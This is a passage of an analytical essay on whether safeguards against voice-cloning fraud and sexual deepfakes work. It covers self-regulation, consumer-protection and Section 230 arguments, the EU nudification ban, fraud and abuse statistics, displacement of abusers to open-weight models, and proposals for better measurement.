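Companies that expect trouble over pollution may be more likely to join, which could make the scheme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by predicting membership from factors such as the characteristics of a company's other plants. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found a worse effect than King and Lenox had. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

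Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Estimates of the reduction at members' plants range from 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If that is right, the code worked where companies already had a strong interest in the result. AI providers would then be more likely to keep promises to protect their own models than promises to protect strangers' voices.

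The Responsible Care scheme required outside certification from 2005. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, offers these audits as proof in its own *Responsible Care Overview*, with the words "Don't just take our word for it". But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), which followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents.

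These results cast doubt on whether audits alone will fix AI companies' safeguards. The chemical code mainly prescribed management practices, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed them even if the company polluted as much as before. To show whether AI safeguards work, auditors would have to attempt the abuse themselves, as the shell-company researchers did, and publish how often they succeeded.

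#### A regulator in the background

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where self-regulation had a better record. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspected their plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also few operators, and regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox conclude that a voluntary scheme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can find out how a company really performs and have no interest in protecting it.

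Voice cloning resembles the chemical industry more than nuclear power because it has many competing sellers and no dedicated regulator. A government could also reward good conduct. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which companies certified as "clean" can effectively delay inspections and possible fines. A similar offer to AI providers would be worth making only if certification depended on tests of the safeguard itself.

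### Can a weak safeguard break the law?

Consumer law might provide some of those penalties. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair practices and deceptive ones, and the Speechify complaint relies on both prohibitions.

On unfairness, the federation argues that people can't reasonably avoid the injury from cloned voices, because anyone with a few seconds of recorded speech can become a victim. It says no benefit outweighs the injury, since identity and consent checks are available at modest cost. It also says Speechify has known about the weakness since at least the Consumer Reports audit.

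The deception argument is about Speechify's consent script. Customers will reasonably assume that software checks their words against the script, and the federation argues that this false impression matters because it affects whether people trust and use the product.

The unfairness argument seems stronger than the deception argument. The script might mislead customers, but they are mostly honest, and the main victims never see it. A company could also comply with a rule against deception alone by removing the fake check and offering no check at all, whereas the unfairness test would still cover it. Speechify could reply that the fraudster causes the injury, and that stricter checks would burden people with dyslexia, for whom its founder started the company. That reply is somewhat persuasive for the basic reading service, but much less so for copying a stranger's voice.

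#### The Section 230 defence

A provider might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why a website is usually not liable for a user's defamatory comment.

The federation's main answer is that Speechify creates the audio. A user supplies a short sample and some text, and Speechify's model turns them into new speech. The law does not protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. In the 2008 Roommates.com case, a federal appeals court denied protection to a housing website that had required users to choose discriminatory preferences from menus.

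The federation's other main argument is that it objects to Speechify's design rather than to anything a user said. It relies on a 2021 case in which the same court allowed a claim against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a feature that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The court held that Snap's duty to design a safe product did not depend on what its users published.

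A company in Speechify's position could reply that the user typed the fraudulent words, and that Roommates.com concerned a website that contributed to the illegality itself. This defence would be serious if the wrong lay only in the text, but in a fake call from a grandchild, much of the deception is in the voice, which the company's model produces. The federation also argues that Section 230 leaves room for consistent state laws, but this argument is weaker because a state claim still fails if it treats the company as the publisher of another person's speech.

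The complaint is a request for the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate, not a lawsuit. Speechify has no duty to answer it unless the FTC or an attorney general acts.

#### State laws on cloned voices

Some state laws address impersonation directly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness. It can also apply to a company that knowingly offers a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A site that sells one singer's cloned voice fits this description well, but a general cloning service could argue that its main function is to copy the voices of people who agree.

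The federation also relies on statutes in Washington and Pennsylvania against digital forgery. Pennsylvania penalises people who create and distribute a close computer-generated likeness of a real person without that person's consent. The federation's most direct argument there concerns the Obama simulator, because Speechify itself offered that voice and the federation found no sign of a licence. Holding the company responsible for clones its customers make is harder, since a court would have to decide who created the forgery and with what intent.

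These laws are in force, but the federation's reading of them is not binding unless a court accepts it. They also apply only to people and companies within reach of the state's courts, which excludes many fraudsters.

### Europe's ban on nudification

The European Union has gone further, and since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

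The ban also affects mainstream providers. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it covers systems built for nudification and systems that companies put on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Filters against sexual deepfakes, previously voluntary in Europe, therefore became a legal duty on 2 December.

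According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €700 million, which could easily outweigh whatever it gained by leaving a filter loose.

The law may add little cost for careful companies. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on it, argued that most providers already had such measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. If she is right, the law mainly raises costs for companies that had spent less on safeguards, which removes some of their advantage over careful rivals.

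The Grok episode built political support for the ban. In mid-January 2026, the European Parliament announced that it intended to push for one, and its committees voted for it on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, according to Eunews. A ban would probably have taken much longer if the Commission had not already opened the AI Act for amendment in November 2025.

Enforcement has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU when its ban on AI nudification came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), published a day later. That is too soon to judge the law, but it shows that these sites didn't close voluntarily in anticipation. Tech Policy Press had warned earlier that enforcement powers were still missing, and that national authorities, the Commission and its AI Office would have to coordinate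 their work. The Swedish news site Techkoll reported that the Commission has only just published draft guidelines on the ban, with a consultation that runs until 8 January 2027. Until the guidelines are final, companies can't be sure which safety measures count as reasonable.

The ban covers audio only when it is intimate or sexually explicit, so it doesn't cover a cloned voice that asks a grandmother for bail money. Another part of the AI Act requires providers, including voice-cloning companies, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of this duty, and Jarovsky adds that systems already on the market had until 2 December. A mark may help investigators trace a recording, but the company doesn't have to ask whether the speaker agreed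 to the cloning.

### What came before each change

The order of events in some well-documented cases gives a rough idea of which kinds of pressure work.

| Provider | What came first | What the provider changed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, 2023 | Press reports of racist fake clips | Announced an end to custom voices for free users | A month at most |
| OpenAI's Sora, 2025 | Objections from Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King's estate | Strengthened protection of likenesses | Weeks |
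| Civitai | Pressure from payment firms, and new legislation | Banned models of real people | Unclear |
| xAI, 2026 | Public outcry over Grok | Limited image generation on the public account | 11 days after it knew of the problem |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Its own discovery of mass copying | Tightened checks on education and start-up accounts | Unclear |
| Speechify, 2026 | Complaint to regulators | Stopped accepting typed consent from developers | Eight weeks |

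In most of these cases, the provider acted after someone who could damage its business objected. Payment firms can be especially effective because they can threaten a company's income without proving anything in court. Government pressure can also overlap with public anger. *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (Werner, 2026) reported in January that X had announced changes while European politicians were already calling for a ban.

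Audits have a weaker record. The script Speechify added after the Consumer Reports audit didn't work, and the stricter rule for developers came only after the complaint to regulators. The audit was still useful, because the federation could build on its findings.

The timing doesn't prove that outside pressure caused any of these changes. These examples are also a biased sample, because companies often improve filters without announcing it, and the press rarely reports those improvements.

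Even when outside pressure works, it tends to fix the part of the problem outsiders can see. Grok's public account, for example, improved before the app and website did. Employees may know about a hidden problem long before anyone else, which is a good reason for the whistleblower protections and incentives that Brookman proposed to the Senate subcommittee.

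## Has abuse fallen, or has it moved?

Some abuse has moved, and nobody can yet say whether the total has fallen. Americans reported losing more to impersonation fraud in 2025 than in 2024. British analysts found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But abuse can grow even while safeguards work, because the tools improve and more people use them. To judge the safeguards, researchers would need an estimate of how much abuse there would have been without them, and nobody has published one.

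### What the fraud figures count

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026). Losses grew by nearly 20% in the last year, and the FTC received more than a million reports. Not all of these scams involve AI. Reports of government impersonators, for example, rose 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't require voice cloning.

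In 2025, the first year the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately, its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, PPC Land reports. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI losses and that the FBI thinks its AI count may be too low. Distress calls with a cloned voice, such as fake family emergencies, accounted for just over $5 million, according to PPC Land.

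Without those distress calls, the FTC's $3.5 billion total would have been only about 0.14% lower, assuming both agencies record similar cases. Even if the true losses from the calls were ten times as high, the difference would be about 1.4%. An effect that small wouldn't be noticeable in a total that grows by nearly 20% in a year, so the total would look much the same whether voice-cloning safeguards worked perfectly or not at all.

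A single large fraud can also far exceed the smaller annual totals. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. That is roughly five times the FBI's figure for a year of losses from cloned-voice distress calls.

### A crying voice on the phone

A recent case in California shows how little a victim can know about the software used. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call Deborah Del Mastro received in May. A man said a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. While her daughter was at work, Del Mastro followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico.

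The voice was probably a clone, but a frightened parent who hears a few seconds of sobbing can't rule out an actress. Arshad doesn't name a tool, and without a recording, no provider could check whether its own tool generated the clip.

Statistics on AI fraud therefore depend heavily on victims' guesses. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults and asked those whose household had lost money to a scam in 2025 what it had involved. About 12% said AI or a deepfake. Only roughly one in ten respondents were in this group, so that figure comes from about 500 accounts, and sampling error alone could put the true share between 9% and 15%. Some victims will have failed to notice a convincing deepfake, and others may have blamed AI for an ordinary impersonator.

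Gallup's 12% is about five times the FBI's 2%. The FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI across all kinds of internet crime, whereas Gallup asked people who had been deceived into losing money about AI directly. Neither method identifies which AI tool was used.

Most victims never appear in federal statistics. Only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, ranging from 3% of scams under $125 to 20% of those of $2,000 or more. Two-thirds of adults said they wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 loss. If a publicity campaign taught them, the official figures could rise even as fraud fell. For example, if scams dropped by 10% while the share reported rose from 13% to 16%, the number of reports would increase by about 11% (0.9 × 16 ÷ 13).

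The FTC and the FBI report very different increases in losses to government impersonators in 2025. The FTC's figure rose by about 17%, from $789 million to $920 million, while the figure in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) almost doubled, from $406 million to $798 million. Differences in definitions or in who reports must explain much of that gap. The trend also depends on whether one counts complaints or losses. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell by 36%, while the losses rose more than elevenfold.

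Surveys can count losses that victims never reported, but a few large losses can skew their estimates. Gallup estimates that scams cost Americans about $68 billion in 2025, over four times the $16 billion in total fraud losses reported to the FTC. The average loss in its survey was $5,578, far above the median of $500, because a few people lost tens of thousands of dollars. A few more or fewer such victims in next year's sample could change the national estimate by billions.

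### Counting sexual deepfakes

Financial losses are a poor measure of sexual abuse, because a child whose classmates share a fake nude may lose no money. Children aged 17 or younger filed 355 AI-related complaints with the FBI in 2025, with total losses of only $126,391, an average of $356 per complaint.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it removed, publishes better evidence. Its analysts assess each image under UK law. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that they treat an AI image like a photograph if nobody could tell it from one, and record cartoon-style images separately.

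IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. But IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total for images and videos together rose by only 14%. That implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of it still images. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third.

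| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | About 7,000 (implied) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not stated |
| Children's reports that somebody had faked a sexual image of them | Not stated | 397 | 420 |

The images then increased again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) is the source of the half-year figure and gives a slightly lower total of 4,512 for 2025. A reader might have credited safeguards with a success after seeing only the 2025 image count, but would have seen a catastrophe in the videos alone.

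These are counts of what analysts found, which depends on where they looked. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff's *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites a 2023 IWF search that found more than 20,000 suspected AI images on one dark-web forum in a single month. Only a minority were illegal, but searching one more forum like that could still greatly change an annual total. One creator may also post a large set of images of the same child. And the IWF can't see material that people keep on their own computers or share through encrypted networks.

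Reports from victims don't depend on where analysts search. British children can ask the IWF to remove sexual images of themselves, and more children said the image was fake in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that the figure includes ordinary image editing as well as AI. Some of the growth may also come from more children hearing about the service.

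### Percentages with no starting number

Much more dramatic figures appear in the press and in security companies' marketing. CBN News, for example, says AI-enabled crimes are "up 456% since last year" but gives no starting number, so the increase could be from 9 cases to 50 or from 90,000 to 500,000. The IWF's 26,385% increase is far larger but less misleading, because the IWF also reports the starting count of 13 videos.

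Figures from companies that sell fraud detection need particular care. Such a company usually counts what its own product flags, so the count can rise because the company has gained customers or improved its software. Suppose it has 100 customers, each faces 10 deepfake attempts a year, and the software catches half. It records 500 attempts. The next year it has 200 customers and catches 80%, so it records 1,600. The company could truthfully announce a 220% increase although each customer faced as many attempts as before. It also has a commercial reason to publicise that increase rather than the number of attempts each customer faced.

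### What people can run at home

People whom a provider turns away may be able to use an open-weight model instead. The IWF cites an estimate that these models trail commercial systems by several months, and warns that the gap is narrowing. This lag hardly matters for making a still image or faking two sentences of speech over a bad phone line, but it matters more for making a long, realistic video.

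Downloadable models are also cheap to use. The files are usually free, and many image models run on an ordinary home computer, without a subscription or an account that a provider could ban. The user can also leave out any safeguard. Hugging Face's consent gate, for instance, has no effect if the person running the voice model doesn't install it.

The skill required is the largest remaining barrier, but it is shrinking. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, citing Europol, describe the release of open image models in 2021 and 2022 as a marked change because people without technical expertise could now misuse them too. Users of open models still have to choose one, install it and learn to get good results, whereas an X user in January 2026 only had to reply to a photograph.

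Businesses can remove that barrier by doing the technical work for their customers. The IWF found subscription sites that let members generate abuse images from ready-made models of particular children, including known victims. Customers of nudify services don't have to install anything either. An abuser refused by a mainstream provider may therefore only need to find one of these services through a search engine and pay by card.

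### The tools offenders choose

The clearest evidence on offenders' choice of tool concerns people who make child abuse images and discuss it on dark-web forums. The IWF calls open-source systems their "tool of choice". Its analysts have seen members advise against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them. Members worry that a company could keep records and identify them. On one forum in December 2025, the IWF found 202 custom models, including some that imitate identified victims.

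Fear of being identified keeps these dark web offenders off hosted services, which is an achievement for the companies that keep and use records that could identify them. But it probably prevents little abuse, because these offenders have a tool they like better. They are also unusually careful, since people who take fewer precautions don't gather on the dark web to discuss precautions.

Other cases are consistent with people using whichever tool is easiest to get. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps, and the authorities identified 11 boys who had made or shared the pictures. South Korea had a much larger wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024, and more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. The IWF, which describes both cases, doesn't name the software, but schoolboys who want to humiliate a classmate seem much less likely than the forum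 members to set up their own model.

Fraud cases provide even less evidence. Brookman's claim that scammers overwhelmingly use commercial tools is plausible, but confirming it would require tracing the software in many cases, as happened with the Biden robocall, and a case like Del Mastro's leaves nothing to trace.

### After a deepfake site closed

In 2025 the forum Mr. Deepfakes shut down about a week after the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes and set up a procedure for removing them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines what happened on three other sites over a year. Users moved to them, and posting there more than made up for the loss. Each of the three sites had more posts and contributors in that year than Mr. Deepfakes had in its seven years.

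The closure alone can't explain that growth. One of the sites had a surge in March, before the forum shut, perhaps because users were following the legislation and had started to look for alternatives. Better and cheaper generators would also have increased posting. The study partly controls for other causes by comparing sections of the same sites, and in five of seven cases the sections for sexual deepfakes grew faster than the others. General growth in the sites' popularity is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but the comparison doesn't separate displaced users from new ones who arrived because the software had improved.

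Mr. Deepfakes was itself a product of displacement. It opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

*No Easy Way Out* (2023) examines what happened to Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, after companies cut off the services that kept it online. Activity collapsed, with an effect on posts of −0.89 on a scale where −1 means that every reading after the disruption was lower than every reading before it. Members quickly moved to the forum's channels on the messaging service Telegram, but went back when the site returned. Activity on a rival forum, Lolcow Farm, did not change significantly. The members evidently wanted that particular community, so pressure on the site reduced activity only while the pressure lasted.

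Both examples concern places where people share material or organise abuse, and a refusal by an image generator might have different results. The closest comparison to such a refusal is Civitai's ban on models of real people. The banned models were re-uploaded to Hugging Face, but the re-uploads don't show how many people kept using them.

### If the abuser can go elsewhere

Critics conclude from this that safeguards on hosted services are futile. They argue that if a free model can do the same job, a refusal by ChatGPT or ElevenLabs only inconveniences honest customers, while abusers switch to the free model. The dark-web forums support this argument, as does the fact that nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

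The usual reply is that most abusers use the easiest tool available, so making abuse harder still reduces the total amount. The best evidence for this is the surge in abusive images made with Grok, which began well after nudify services and open-weight models became available.

Both sides can be right, depending on whether they count people or pictures. Suppose 1,000 people misuse an image service: 900 casual users who make two pictures each and 100 committed users who make 100 each. A new filter stops them all, and then 5% of the casual users and 90% of the committed users move to another tool.

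| | Before the filter | After the filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making abusive pictures | 1,000 | 135 | −87% |
| Abusive pictures | 11,800 | 9,090 | −23% |

Counting pictures, as the IWF does, would make this filter look weak even though 865 people had stopped. Most of their victims would probably be classmates, colleagues or former partners, who suffer a good deal from only two pictures. The number of abusers therefore matters more to these victims than the number of pictures.

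Criminologists have measured displacement for decades, mostly after local interventions such as better street lighting or extra police patrols. They compare the target area with the streets around it and with a similar area farther away. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 100 to 110 next door, and stay the same in the distant area. Then the intervention moved 10 burglaries next door and prevented 30.

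Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention projects and found displacement in 26% of the comparisons. In another 27%, crime also fell nearby. Where crime moved, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area. These findings are good evidence against the idea that blocked offenders always go elsewhere.

Findings on the displacement of crimes such as burglary apply only partly to AI. A burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar street, whereas someone refused by a chatbot can open another website in seconds. Displacement also depends on profit. A fraudster who earns thousands of dollars from each successful call has good reason to try five tools, while a teenager acting on impulse may give up after one refusal. I therefore expect much less displacement for casual fake nudes than for organised fraud, but no study has measured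 either directly.

### Records that would settle it

Providers could supply the most useful missing numbers, which are how many abusive requests they blocked and roughly how many got through. They could estimate the second number by reviewing a random sample of the output their filters passed. Suppose a provider blocks 20,000 abusive images in a month and lets 10 million images through. If reviewers check 10,000 of the images that got through and find 5 abusive ones, the filter missed about 5,000 and caught roughly 80%. With only 5 examples, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 1,600 to 11,700, so the provider would need a larger sample to measure improvement from month to month. It would also have to protect the privacy of customers whose pictures the reviewers saw.

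This would be much better than a list of bans without totals, but it would still cover only one company. Outsiders could fill part of the gap by repeating the same audit every six months. The voice-cloning tests of 2024, 2025 and 2026 used different companies, voices and methods, so it is hard to tell whether the industry improved. With 100 independent attempts in each round, a fall in the bypass rate from 80% to 60% would be very unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 80% to 75% could easily be. The auditors should keep some of the voices and photographs secret, so that companies can't tune their filters to the test, and should include the least careful services that an abuser might turn to.

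Police and fraud agencies could record which tool an offender used. The FBI has already added a label for AI, so it could add a field for the software and fill it in when investigators seize a computer or a provider confirms a match. Thoroughly investigating a few hundred randomly chosen cases a year would reveal more than collecting victims' guesses in every complaint. The IWF could start with the images it finds that still contain data naming the model and software. Many offenders remove that data, so these images would over-represent careless offenders, but even a rough annual breakdown would indicate whether people were leaving hosted services for open-weight models.

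Researchers could use such records to study the effects of rule changes. For example, they could compare visits to nudify services and reports from victims in Europe with those in countries that have no ban, before and after the EU's ban took effect. If European visits fell but victim reports stayed the same, abusers probably moved to tools that leave no web traffic. If both fell relative to other countries, that would be the first good evidence that making these tools harder to reach reduces the abuse itself.
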